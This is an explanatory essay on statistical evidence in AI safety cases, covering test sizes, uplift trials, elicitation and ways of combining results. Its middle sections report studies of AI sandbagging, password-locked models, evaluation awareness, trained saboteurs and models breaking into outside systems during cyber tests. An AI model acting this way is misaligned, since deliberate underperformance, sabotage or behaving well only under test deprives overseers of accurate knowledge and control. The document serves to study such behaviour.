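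Testing for several capabilities calls for a further adjustment. If a model has ten dangerous capabilities, each exactly at its threshold, and the company runs an independent 5 per cent test for each, there is a 40 per cent chance that it will wrongly declare at least one of them absent. The Bonferroni correction, one of two that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose, divides the 5 per cent by the number of capabilities. For ten capabilities and a threshold of 1 per cent, this raises the number of clean trials needed for each from 299 to 528. The company needs this correction if it relies on each finding separately. If it claims only that all ten capabilities are absent, and only when all ten tests support that claim, the ordinary 5 per cent standard is enough, because the company would make a false claim only if the tests missed every dangerous capability the model has.

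Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials to support the policy claims that accompanied them. Even a large enough test covers only the kind of task it sampled. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study when results on some tasks can support a guarantee about a whole family of them. They show that, for tests in several environments, the amount of data needed depends on a statistical measure of how widely the environments are spread.

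### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Aviation engineers faced an extreme version of this problem decades ago. Civil aircraft have to keep catastrophic failures below about one per billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for thirty years has roughly a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in a given system.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked whether black-box testing, which examines only how a system behaves from the outside, could ever show such a low rate. They imagined an observer with no prior knowledge of a program's failure rate, who watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another t hours without one is then:

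t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so after 1,000 clean hours the program has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. The chance is 95 per cent for only the next 53 hours. For an even chance of surviving another billion hours, the program would first have to run cleanly for a billion hours, or about 115,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that even 1,000 copies running at once would need more than a century.

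Self-driving cars face the same difficulty. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) note that showing a very low accident rate by road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles. AI developers have an advantage because they can send a model thousands of requests in parallel, and there is no fixed limit on how many trials are feasible. In a retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) rejected the common belief that they had set a numerical limit for all systems. They also wrote that as faster computers make long tests possible, other doubts become more important, such as whether the test equipment and the procedure for judging the results can be trusted. In AI testing, running more automated trials does not help if the grading program misses the harmful answers.

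Aircraft do meet their targets, because testing only adds to the confidence engineers already have from examining the design for faults. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers are already 95 per cent confident that a system has no faults. If it then runs for n hours without failing, they can expect about another 10n hours without a failure. A system that needs 100,000 safe hours in its first year would therefore need only 10,000 hours of testing, and its record in that year would help justify operating it for the next.

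Developers of AI models can't yet gain much confidence in this way. Bloomfield and Rushby think it infeasible to understand systems that learn from examples well enough, because nobody can examine their inner workings closely enough. They recommend surrounding such systems with simpler ones that engineers can check. A developer might have other reasons for a favourable prior, such as the record of smaller models, but if the prior is strong, the test adds little. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but will test for only a thousand, has to believe in roughly that chance from the start.

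Fixing the failures that testers find brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose engineers repaired each fault as it appeared. After 40 failures, the system had run for 22 times its estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130, for about 70 times. The most frequent faults tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find, and repairing them improves the system less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a company that retrains its model after a failed test can't just add the failure-free trials from before retraining to the new ones.

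Some safety claims can tolerate a failure rate higher than one in a billion. Bloomfield and Rushby offer a rough scale, which they call speculative, on which one in a thousand is weak assurance, one in a million is modest and one in a billion is strong. For existential risks they suggest one in a trillion. A test with no failures in 3,000 requests supports only weak assurance on this scale.

### A laboratory trial with novices

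Comparing the rates in two groups takes more data than putting a bound on the rate in one. A run of 299 requests with no harmful result is enough to rule out a harm rate of 1 per cent, but Kaur calculates that reliably detecting a drop from 1 per cent in one model to 0.5 per cent in another takes nearly 3,700 requests for each. Trials that measure uplift, the extra success that people have with an AI system's help, also compare two groups, and each data point in them is a person rather than a request.

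The largest such trial in a physical laboratory ran from June to August 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. Participants worked without human guidance for 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

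The researchers' main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) did so, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with AI having any effect from cutting the success rate by three quarters to more than doubling it.

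The trial was inconclusive because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, they estimate that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

Given nine successes, the probability of a four-to-five split between the groups is about 25 per cent if AI made no difference and about 10.5 per cent if it doubled the odds of success. The result therefore favours "no help" over "doubled odds" by a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, and over "tripled odds" by about 6. Someone who learns only that the difference was not statistically significant has weaker evidence. That outcome has a probability of at least 95 per cent if AI made no difference and 64 per cent if it doubled the odds,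 so it favours "no help" over "doubled odds" by a ratio of only about 1.5.

Other results from the trial suggest that AI did help somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent in the internet group, and they finished about six days earlier. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimates that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and puts the probability of any improvement at 85.5 per cent. (The upper limit happens to match the one for the main measure.)

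This estimate should be treated with some caution because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. But it uses much more of the data than the main measure, and several alternative models gave similar overall estimates. A 1.4-fold gain on each of three successive tasks could also compound to about 2.7-fold. However, the model's estimate of the improvement in completing all three core tasks is only 1.32-fold, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

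A safety case needs to compare these intervals with the smallest uplift that would be dangerous. If that were a fivefold increase, the trial would be fairly good evidence that these models did not give these novices dangerous uplift. If it were a doubling, the evidence would be inconclusive, since every interval runs from below 1 to above 2. Hong and colleagues point out that researchers have not agreed on how much uplift matters, so a developer should set that threshold, like the loss ratio, before seeing the results.

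The trial supports a modest benefit from AI but gives no sign that it turned novices into competent virologists. The result counts against a very large effect, but not against a smaller one that might still concern a regulator. It is too weak for a developer to cite "no significant difference" as proof that its model gave no help, or for a critic to cite the 1.42 estimate as an established increase.

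A trial large enough to reliably detect a doubling in the odds of success would be expensive. With a success rate of 6.6 per cent in the internet group, a standard calculation gives roughly 450 people in each group for a 90 per cent chance of detecting that effect, about six times as many as took part. A trial that measured progress step by step, as Hong and colleagues recommend, would need fewer people. But an early step, such as ordering the right materials, is further from the harm than a finished virus, so a precise result for that step may be weaker evidence about the danger.

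The result is also limited to the models of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate, since newer models and tools may help more and the participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. There appears to be no later randomised trial in a physical laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested one group of 10 novices from outside the sciences and another of 47 with scientific backgrounds. Both groups answered questions and wrote code on computers, so the results can't show whether a newer model would help a novice keep cells alive.

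## Tests that may have missed a capability

The bounds in the previous section assume that the test tasks resemble the real activity and that the model performs as well as it can on them. If either assumption is false, a model can fail 3,000 trials in a row and still be dangerous. How strongly a null result counts against a capability depends on how likely the test is to detect that capability in a model that has it.

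### Two elicitation rates

Kaur expresses this idea with two rates. The rate q₁ is the probability that a procedure brings out the capability in a model that has it. The rate q₀ is the probability that the procedure seems to bring it out in a model that lacks it, for example because a faulty grading program accepts a wrong answer. If n independent runs show no sign of the capability, the likelihood ratio in favour of safety is:

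[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)]^n

In the earlier examples, q₀ was 5 per cent for both tests, while q₁ was 40 per cent for the poor test and 95 per cent for the good one, which gave ratios of 1.58 and 19. For one clean result to reach the ratio of 11.1 needed for public release, q₁ would have to be at least 91 per cent.

If the two rates are equal, the fraction is 1 and so is every power of it, so a null result is worthless no matter how often the company repeats the test. The rates can be equal because the procedure succeeds too easily, as when a team of attackers breaks into safe and unsafe models equally often. They can also be equal because the procedure never succeeds. If the hacking exercises are so hard, or the tools so poor, that even a dangerous model would solve none of them, both rates are zero.

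A test can miss a capable model for three main reasons: the model can't do the test tasks despite having the capability, the testers' methods don't bring out its ability, or it doesn't try. The chance of detecting the capability, q₁, is roughly the product of the chances of avoiding each failure. If these are 90, 80 and 95 per cent, q₁ is only 68 per cent. With a false-positive rate, q₀, of 5 per cent, a clean result is about 3 times as likely from a model without the capability as from one with it. Perfect elicitation would raise this ratio to 6.6, while ruling out sandbagging would raise it only to 3.4, so this company should spend its money on elicitation first.

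More runs would not help this company much, because the exponent n applies only if each run is an independent chance to detect the capability.

### Positive controls

To work out q₁, the company has to run the same procedure on a model it knows has the capability, called a positive control, because the null result alone isn't enough. Medical laboratories do something similar when they test a sample known to contain a virus alongside their patients' samples. If the test misses the virus in the known sample, the laboratory can't rely on the patients' negative results.

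The company might test its forty hacking exercises on a stronger model that experts have already used to break into realistic systems. If that model completes only six exercises with the company's prompts and tools, the new model's score of four is no longer reassuring. Kaur notes that AI laboratories routinely build reference models with known capabilities but almost never report how often their procedures detect those capabilities.

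The company also needs to know q₀, which is harder to measure when no one is sure which models are acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper bound, because overestimating q₀ errs on the side of caution by making the null result look weaker than it is.

A few controls establish very little about q₁. If a procedure detects the capability in all of k controls, the 95 per cent lower bound on q₁ is 0.05^(1/k). Three detections in three controls give a lower bound of only 37 per cent, and ten in ten give 74 per cent. Showing that q₁ is at least 91 per cent would take 34 controls, with the capability detected in all of them. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an automated auditor from Anthropic found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models, which gives a lower bound of 39 per cent. These bounds assume that the controls are a fair sample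 of the dangerous models that might arise, but developers usually build the controls themselves.

A control also has to be able to fail in the same way as the model under test. A cooperative control can expose clumsy prompts or badly chosen exercises, but it can't show whether the procedure would catch a model that deliberately underperforms. Kaur points out that if the tested model behaves differently once it recognises a test, the q₁ measured on the control is too high.

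After some of its models broke into real outside systems during cyber tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap by accident in August 2026, while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in that set. However well the search worked elsewhere, it could not have detected an incident in files it didn't cover. Planting a known incident in each set beforehand might have exposed the gap.

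### Poor elicitation

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart set out the assumptions behind capability tests. Testers assume that they have thought of the relevant threats, that their tasks are good proxies, that they have drawn out the model's abilities and that the model isn't sandbagging. To forecast what later models will do, they also assume that milder warning signs will appear before a dangerous capability does.

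A clear example of poor elicitation involves buffer overflows, programming errors that let an attacker write data outside the memory set aside for it. In the original run of the CyberSecEval 2 test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of these flaws. The Naptime project then gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, and it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The original score was accurate for its set-up but almost worthless as evidence of what the model could do.

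Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can't establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation is as good as it can be. This is right if the limit has to be certain, but a safety case needs less than certainty. A null result from a procedure with a q₁ of 95 per cent would be strong evidence that the model lacks the capability, though it is hard in practice to show that q₁ is that high.

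The standard for elicitation also depends on the threat. For misuse, the testers only have to do better than the attackers. They can use a version of the model without safety training, or train the model on the dangerous task, while an attacker using the public version can do neither. This advantage disappears if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. The advantage matters less when the threat is a model acting on its own, because the model might use abilities that no human tester has managed to draw out.

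A failing model can also become capable without better tools. Barnett and Thiergart observe that a model can learn from material in its context while it works, so a model that narrowly fails at each part of an attack might pick up the missing skills along the way. A company that stops testing as soon as the model fails each part separately would miss this.

Anthropic (2025) acknowledged a possible gap of this kind in its pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, which tested the model's ability to sabotage work and deceive people: "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities." This means q₁ in the formula may be low, but readers can't adjust for that without some idea of how low.

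### Proxy tasks that differ from the real activity

A proxy task is valid for a given claim if performance on it predicts performance at the real activity. Kaur draws on a similar rule in medicine. Trials sometimes measure something convenient, such as blood pressure, in place of the outcome that matters, such as strokes, and the substitute is acceptable only if it predicts that outcome in the patients concerned.

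An inability argument requires that every dangerous model be able to do the proxy task, so an easy task that every attacker must be able to perform works well. A model that can't read a program's source code and spot an obvious flaw is unlikely to break into a power station, although a model that can spot the flaw may still be harmless. Success in a full simulated attack is alarming, but failure is weaker evidence of inability than failure at the easy task, because a dangerous model might be stopped by a hurdle that exists only in the simulation.

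A developer can therefore make the same test look more or less impressive by changing the claim. It shouldn't defend a null result by pointing out that its exercises were realistic and demanding, since capable models are most likely to fail demanding exercises. The same question arises for the proxy tasks in Google DeepMind's scheming safety case, discussed in a later section.

Sets of harmful requests are also proxies for what users will actually send. Kaur compared two widely used sets with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared wording, the test requests had an average similarity of about 0.18 to one another and about 0.06 to the real queries. A second measure, based on meaning, gave nearly the same figures. The tests therefore cover a narrow range of what people might ask.

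Kaur acknowledges that this comparison has a large gap, because the real queries came from ordinary users, while the test sets are supposed to resemble attacks. The test sets may resemble real attacks closely, but there appears to be no large public collection of real attacks to check them against. Until someone builds one, a developer that applies the rule of three to a test with no failures bounds the harm rate only for requests like those in the test. To extend that bound to real attackers, the developer needs a separate argument that their requests are similar.

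Forecasts also rely on a proxy. Early versions of the safety policies at Anthropic and Google DeepMind relied on a "safety buffer", assuming that a model would show a milder precursor of each dangerous capability before the capability itself. A developer could then keep training until the precursor appeared. Barnett and Thiergart object that the capability might follow the precursor before the next scheduled test, or that a single advance might produce both at once. The experiments on hidden capabilities described below test single models at one moment, so they leave the evidence for this assumption as it was in 2024.

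### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is hard to measure because testers don't already know what the model can do. To get around this, researchers in *Propensities Please* (2026) gave Kimi K2.6 a harmless test but told it the test stood in for a dangerous-capability evaluation, and they trained it on documents that reinforced this claim. They counted only questions the model had answered correctly under ordinary conditions, so they knew it could answer them.

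With this design, some drop in score would happen by chance, because a model that guessed correctly once may guess wrongly the next time. A fair comparison therefore needs a second run under ordinary conditions. The model also had instructions to underperform on dangerous-capability tests, so the design can show whether a model follows such instructions when it believes the test is genuine, but not how often a model would sandbag without them.

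*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether experts can tell a sandbagging model from an honest one. In a game between two teams from the AI Security Institute, the red team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password gave no help with the tasks, so a higher score with it proved that the model had the ability. The rules required the password to raise scores by at least ten percentage points.

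The blue team did not know which of the five models were sandbagging. It first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity, and classified only one model correctly. It wrongly accused all three honest models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. After another 80 person-hours, this time with permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

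A company that relied on the first round's verdicts would have released the wrong model. But the sample is too small to estimate q₁ or q₀, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, and the red team was trying hard to win. The blue team did much better in an earlier practice game, in which the red team made only a token effort, but still missed one sandbagger.

Training was far better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. After the blue team trained each sandbagging model on one correct answer from the test, the model performed at its full ability. The same training sometimes also raised the scores of honest models, so a higher score did not prove that a model had held back. Training on a different test, or training the model not to refuse, was unreliable.

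For an inability argument, a company may only need to remove sandbagging, not detect it. The company wants to know how well its model can hack, and the score after training shows this whether the earlier score was low because of sandbagging or poor prompting. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* gives a reason to detect sandbagging anyway, since a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways. A company that only corrects the score could miss that deception, which is the more serious problem.

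The remedy also has practical limits, because outside evaluators often lack the access they would need to train a model. Correct demonstrations are also hard to write for open-ended tasks with no single right answer. Barnett and Thiergart argued in 2024 that training might expose a hidden skill that humans can demonstrate, but not one that no human has. The auditing game supports the first part of that argument but can't settle the second, because all its tests had known answers.

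Not every kind of training recovers a missed capability. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning could fail to do so in models trained to underperform. However, monitors detected these models, and training on worked examples quickly restored the capability.

In both studies, the researchers made the models sandbag. Taylor and colleagues warn that their password-locked models may be easier to restore than a model that sandbags without being made to. Such a model might also be easier to catch if it had to reason openly about when to underperform, or harder to catch if it adapted to the testers' methods. Both sandbaggers in the final game came from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B, which is another reason not to treat the result as a general detection rate.

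Even a modest chance of undetected sandbagging weakens a good test considerably. In the earlier example, the test had a q₁ of 95 per cent, measured on a cooperative control. If a capable model has a one in five chance of sandbagging successfully, the true q₁ is 76 per cent and the likelihood ratio falls from 19 to about 4, which is no longer enough for public release. The one in five figure is an assumption, since nobody has measured how likely successful sandbagging is.

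Barrett and colleagues describe sandbagging as adding an "unmeasurable error" to every statement about what a system can do. In their case study of an AI agent that writes code for robots, they avoid the problem by relying on controls that don't depend on capability tests. Code checks apply to what the agent produced, and physical safeguards around the robots work the same way however skilled the agent is.

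### Alignment assessments and evaluation awareness

Capability tests measure what a model can do, and training can help reveal skills that testers missed. If a model starts solving hacking exercises after one demonstration, it almost certainly had most of the skill already. Training doesn't help in the same way with alignment assessments, which examine what a model tends to do, such as whether it would sabotage its developer's research. Training a model on good behaviour may change those tendencies, so testers learn little about how it would have behaved before.

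Testers mostly have to place the model in staged situations and watch. A model that recognises the staging may behave better than it would in real use, a problem known as evaluation awareness. In one set of staged tests, the AI Security Institute found no confirmed case of any of four leading models sabotaging safety research. However, it also tested whether two Claude models could tell tests from real use, and both could when prompted to do so. A clean record is weaker evidence when the model can recognise a test.

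Researchers can make positive controls for alignment by training a model to misbehave. In an early example, Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), teams of researchers investigated a model without knowing what objective their colleagues had given it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, applied the idea to a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign ones.

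An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor had two hours to study the results. He correctly identified all three saboteurs and both benign models. He put the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each benign model. Only one of the saboteurs was identifiable from the agent's own summaries and average scores. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts, but averaging them with thousands of others hid the evidence. A developer that reports only average scores could lose its best evidence this way.

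This result is useful, and developers rarely test their own audits this way, but it supports only a narrow claim. Three detections out of three put the lower bound on q₁ at 37 per cent, and Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide. The audit would probably catch a model that sabotages openly, but we don't know how often it would catch one that recognises a test and behaves well until release.

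METR (2026) raised the same doubt in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement was over the sensitivity of the alignment assessment (q₁). It thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested that similar behaviour might remain undiscovered. These misses are informative because they are real cases, not models built for the purpose, but a test that misses minor faults can still catch serious ones.

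Anthropic's confidence depends only partly on that assessment. According to a second METR (2026) review, the company considers it relatively unlikely that a model trained by its current methods would have dangerous and coherent goals of its own. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic bases its expectations on experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates and the difficulty of producing subtly misaligned models even on purpose. These are reasons for a favourable prior. METR objects to the likelihood ratio of the assessment, so one can accept Anthropic's prior and still think the assessment added little to it.

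Safety cases also risk circular reasoning. Anthropic supports its alignment assessment with the claim that its models can't undermine the assessment, partly because they are unreliable at complex tasks. This claim is about capability, and capability tests are trustworthy only if the model isn't sandbagging. One reason to think it isn't sandbagging is that it passed the alignment assessment. A model that was both skilled at deception and inclined to deceive could pass both tests. A safety case needs some evidence that doesn't rely on this circular reasoning, such as scores after training on correct answers.

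Anthropic concedes much of this in its later 2026 risk report. Kumari reports that the company thinks that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that it measures this imperfectly. A model might lower its score on a dangerous-capability test because someone told it to, or in order to be released or face less monitoring. In another audit, Anthropic drew its main case studies from transcripts in which the model never mentioned being tested, but a model can recognise a test without saying so.

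Anthropic is trying to make its scenarios more realistic by basing them on real internal transcripts. It also intends to keep other arguments that don't depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring models in use. This seems right, since a monitor can catch harmful behaviour that no staged test provoked. But Anthropic adds that models may understand its monitoring better than researchers think, so monitoring shares some of the weakness of staged tests.

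A monitor that flags nothing has produced a null result, so monitors need positive controls too. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected its description of how it had tested its monitoring, three days after the date on a risk report that discussed Claude Mythos Preview. The red team had attacked only one key component of the system.

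## Combining several weak results

Suppose the company can't improve its poor test but can run several others like it. As before, one clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.60, or 1.58. If the tests are independent, the ratios multiply. Five clean results have a combined ratio of 9.95, just short of the 11.1 required for public release in the earlier example. Six have a combined ratio of 15.8, which is enough.

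The tests have to be independent both among models that have the capability and among models that lack it. Within each group, models that pass one test must be no more likely than the others to pass the next. Each test's miss rate doesn't show whether this is true.

### Common causes

Suppose, for illustration, that a capable model has a 30 per cent chance of hiding its ability on every test, and that a hiding model never shows a sign. If capable models that don't hide show nothing 43 per cent of the time, each test still misses 60 per cent of capable models overall. No single test looks worse than before, but the probability that a capable model passes all five is now:

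0.3 + 0.7 × 0.43^5 ≈ 0.31

A harmless model passes all five with probability 0.95^5, or about 0.77. The combined ratio is therefore about 2.5, compared with almost 10 if the tests were independent.

| Clean results | Ratio if independent | Ratio with 30% hiding | Added by the last result, with hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 2.51 | 2.11 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 3.97 | 2.41 | 1.15 |
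| 4 | 6.28 | 2.52 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 9.95 | 2.50 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 15.8 | 2.42 | 0.97 |

If capable models might hide their capability, a fifth clean result counts very slightly against safety. A capable model that wasn't hiding would almost certainly have shown a sign in the first four tests, so one that passed all four is probably hiding and would pass the fifth too. A harmless model is slightly less likely to pass the fifth test, because it has a 5 per cent chance of setting off a false alarm.

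Even with no false alarms, the ratio could never exceed 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3, because 30 per cent of capable models pass however many tests the company runs. With false alarms at 5 per cent, clean results on these tests can raise the ratio to 11.1 only if the chance that a capable model hides its capability is below about 5 per cent.

Kaur reaches a similar limit through information theory. If a model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is under test, everything the testers observe depends on that strategy. The combined results then can't carry more information about the model's safety than the strategy does. Kaur leaves open how to combine the limits of different kinds of evidence, such as benchmarks and trials with human volunteers.

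Some common causes don't involve deception. If the same grading program marks all five tests and has a 30 per cent chance of missing every success, the limit is again 3.3. The tests may also share a clumsy set of tools, or the company may have run them all on an early version of the model. Kaur counts a repeated attack by human testers as independent only if it uses a different operator or random seed and carries nothing over from earlier attempts. This removes some common causes, but changing the operator doesn't help if the model hides its ability from everyone.

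### What a second result adds

Write E1 and E2 for two results and C for the claim they support. Barrett and colleagues take from Assurance 2.0 a formula for how much the second result adds once the first is known:

P(C | E1 and E2) / P(C | E1) = P(E2 | C and E1) / P(E2 | E1)

The left side is the factor by which E2 raises confidence in the claim. The right side compares how likely E2 is if the claim is true with how likely a reviewer already thought it was after seeing E1. A second result therefore raises confidence most when the claim makes it likely but the first result alone does not.

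After one clean result, the reviewer in the running example is 93.4 per cent sure that the model is harmless. If the tests are independent, the reviewer expects a second clean result with a probability of 92.7 per cent. A harmless model gives a clean result with a probability of 95 per cent, so the second result multiplies the reviewer's confidence by 0.95/0.927, or 1.025, and raises it to 95.8 per cent. If 30 per cent of capable models hide their capability, the reviewer expects a second clean result with a probability of 93.5 per cent, and confidence rises only to 95.0 per cent. The second result is less surprising in this case because a capable model that passed once is more likely to be hiding than the average capable model.

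Barrett and colleagues apply the idea to monitoring for new kinds of cyberattack. A developer might watch criminal chat groups and share reports with companies' security teams. The second source adds a lot if it reveals attacks the first misses, and very little if both usually reveal the same ones.

Adding a different kind of evidence can also raise the total when repeating the same test no longer does. Suppose the company has four clean results, with a combined ratio of 2.52, and a fifth test of the same kind would add nothing. It instead trains the model on correct answers before testing it again. If this procedure misses only 20 per cent of capable models, even among those that passed the first four tests by hiding their capability, a clean result has a ratio of 0.95 / 0.20, or 4.75. The total rises to about 12, which is enough for public release.

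Weak results make a stronger case together when the tests fail for different reasons, even if the tests look alike. Hacking exercises, code reviews and written questions look very different, but a model can hide its ability on all three. Repeating the same hacking exercises after training can help, because a model that hides its ability successfully on the first run may be unable to do so on the second.

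### Converging evidence and chains of premises

Weak results combine into stronger evidence only when they support the same claim. If a conclusion depends on several premises, each uncertain premise lowers confidence in the conclusion.

The seven-part fragment that Barrett and colleagues took from the cyber template is a chain of premises. Its conclusion is that the developer will detect any new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. Monitoring must detect the attack within one day, staff must revise the safety case within the next five, and the developer must take the system offline within one day of the safety claim becoming false. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence and a side claim that the evidence is suitable, which makes six components. The seventh is a side claim that the three claims together are enough.

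Suppose the developer wants 95 per cent confidence in the conclusion and has the same confidence, p, in every component. If the components are independent, their probabilities multiply:

p^7 = 0.95, so p = 0.9927

The other method adds up the doubts, where the doubt about a component is 1 − p. The chance that at least one component fails can't be greater than the sum of their separate chances of failing, so seven doubts may total at most 5 per cent:

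7 × (1 − p) = 0.05, so p = 0.9929

Adding the doubts is the more cautious method, because it overstates the total doubt whenever two components can fail together. The two methods nearly agree here because the doubts are tiny. When Barrett and colleagues tried illustrative confidences between 60 and 90 per cent, multiplying them gave about 17 per cent, while the doubts added up to 150 per cent, which left no confidence.

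Barrett and colleagues worried that the independence assumption was wrong, since the same budget and staff might support all three activities. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that multiplying the figures gives the exact probability in this case. Staff revise the safety case only after monitoring has detected an attack, and removal depends on both earlier steps, so each figure is the chance of success given that the previous steps worked, and multiplying such figures doesn't require independence. The reply is right provided the experts estimated each figure that way.

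How the claims relate can matter more than how confident anyone is in each. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with three claims that have confidences of 90, 85 and 80 per cent:

| Relation between the claims | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and their dependence is unknown | Add the doubts | At least 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
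| They support the same conclusion but overlap completely | Take the highest | 90% |
| They support the same conclusion independently | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

Multiplying the doubts, as in the last calculation, can badly overstate the evidence. It makes sense if confidence is the share of possible problems that the evidence has ruled out, which is how Bloomfield and Rushby picture it. But they also recommend using the posterior to measure confidence in a claim that rests on evidence, and the posterior includes the prior. Suppose a reviewer starts 90 per cent sure that a model is harmless and sees two tests that provide no evidence either way. Confidence after either test is still 90 per cent, yet multiplying the two 10 per cent doubts leaves a doubt of 1 per cent, which raises confidence to 99 per cent. Multiplying likelihood ratios avoids this error because it counts the prior only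 once.

### Arguments with two legs

Engineers have long supported important claims with two separate lines of argument, known as legs. For the protection software at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, one leg relied on the quality of the design process and the other on direct evaluation of the finished system. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) tried to calculate how much confidence a second leg adds.

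In one example, protection software responds correctly to 4,603 test demands in a row. This gives 99 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand demands, assuming that the tests resemble real use. If there is a 1 per cent chance that they don't, the total doubt roughly doubles, from 1 to 2 per cent. Further testing can shrink the original doubt almost to nothing, but it can't reduce the doubt about the assumption. A second leg of the argument can reduce that doubt if it rests on a different assumption.

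Let α be the doubt that remains when a leg's assumption is true, and r the chance that the assumptions of both legs are false. Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously treat the claim as false in that case, and give two sound legs no more credit than one. The doubt about the claim is then at most:

α × (1 − r) + r

Suppose α is 10 per cent and each assumption has a 10 per cent chance of being false. One leg gives 81 per cent confidence. Two legs give 85.5 per cent if there is a 5 per cent chance that both assumptions are false, and 89.1 per cent if that chance is 1 per cent. If the assumptions always fail together, confidence stays at 81 per cent with the second leg.

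Two different kinds of evidence, or "legs", can together give more confidence than either gives alone. Bloomfield and Littlewood combine a testing leg, which gives 81 per cent confidence, with a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification, which gives 90 per cent. If the two legs' assumptions are independent, the combined confidence is 98.1 per cent.

Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that independence is often believable, because finding one assumption false suggests that the engineers misunderstand the system in other ways too. They also cite research showing that physicists around the world overestimated the accuracy of their measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light, for more than a century, even though rivals checked one another's work.

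Littlewood and Wright (2007) modelled the dependence directly in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*. Their testing leg can fail because the oracle, which judges the test results, is faulty. Their proof leg can fail because the specification is wrong, which also makes a faulty oracle more likely. In one example, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 12 per cent and the two together leave 4.5 per cent, whereas multiplying the two doubts would give 1.4 per cent. In another, testing alone leaves 7.4 per cent and adding the proof lowers that only to 6.2 per cent.

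### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which a favourable result makes the claim less likely. If a wrong specification and a faulty oracle nearly always occur together, a successful proof slightly lowers the confidence that testing had produced. Their model assumes that a proof against a wrong specification always succeeds, whereas a proof against a correct one can fail. A successful proof therefore makes a wrong specification more likely, and so also a faulty oracle, in which case the clean test record is little evidence for the claim.

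In a more extreme case, where testing is the only evidence, an observer starts out 99.6 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in a thousand runs. After the system completes 17,921 runs without a recorded failure, the observer's confidence falls to 66.8 per cent.

The observer expected that, if the specification was correct, the system would fail about once in 2,500 runs. That rate is well within the limit, but it would produce about seven failures in a test of this length. The test recorded none, which was so surprising that the observer raised the probability of a faulty oracle from 0.6 per cent to 47 per cent. The observer also believed that a faulty oracle usually came with a wrong specification and a much less reliable system.

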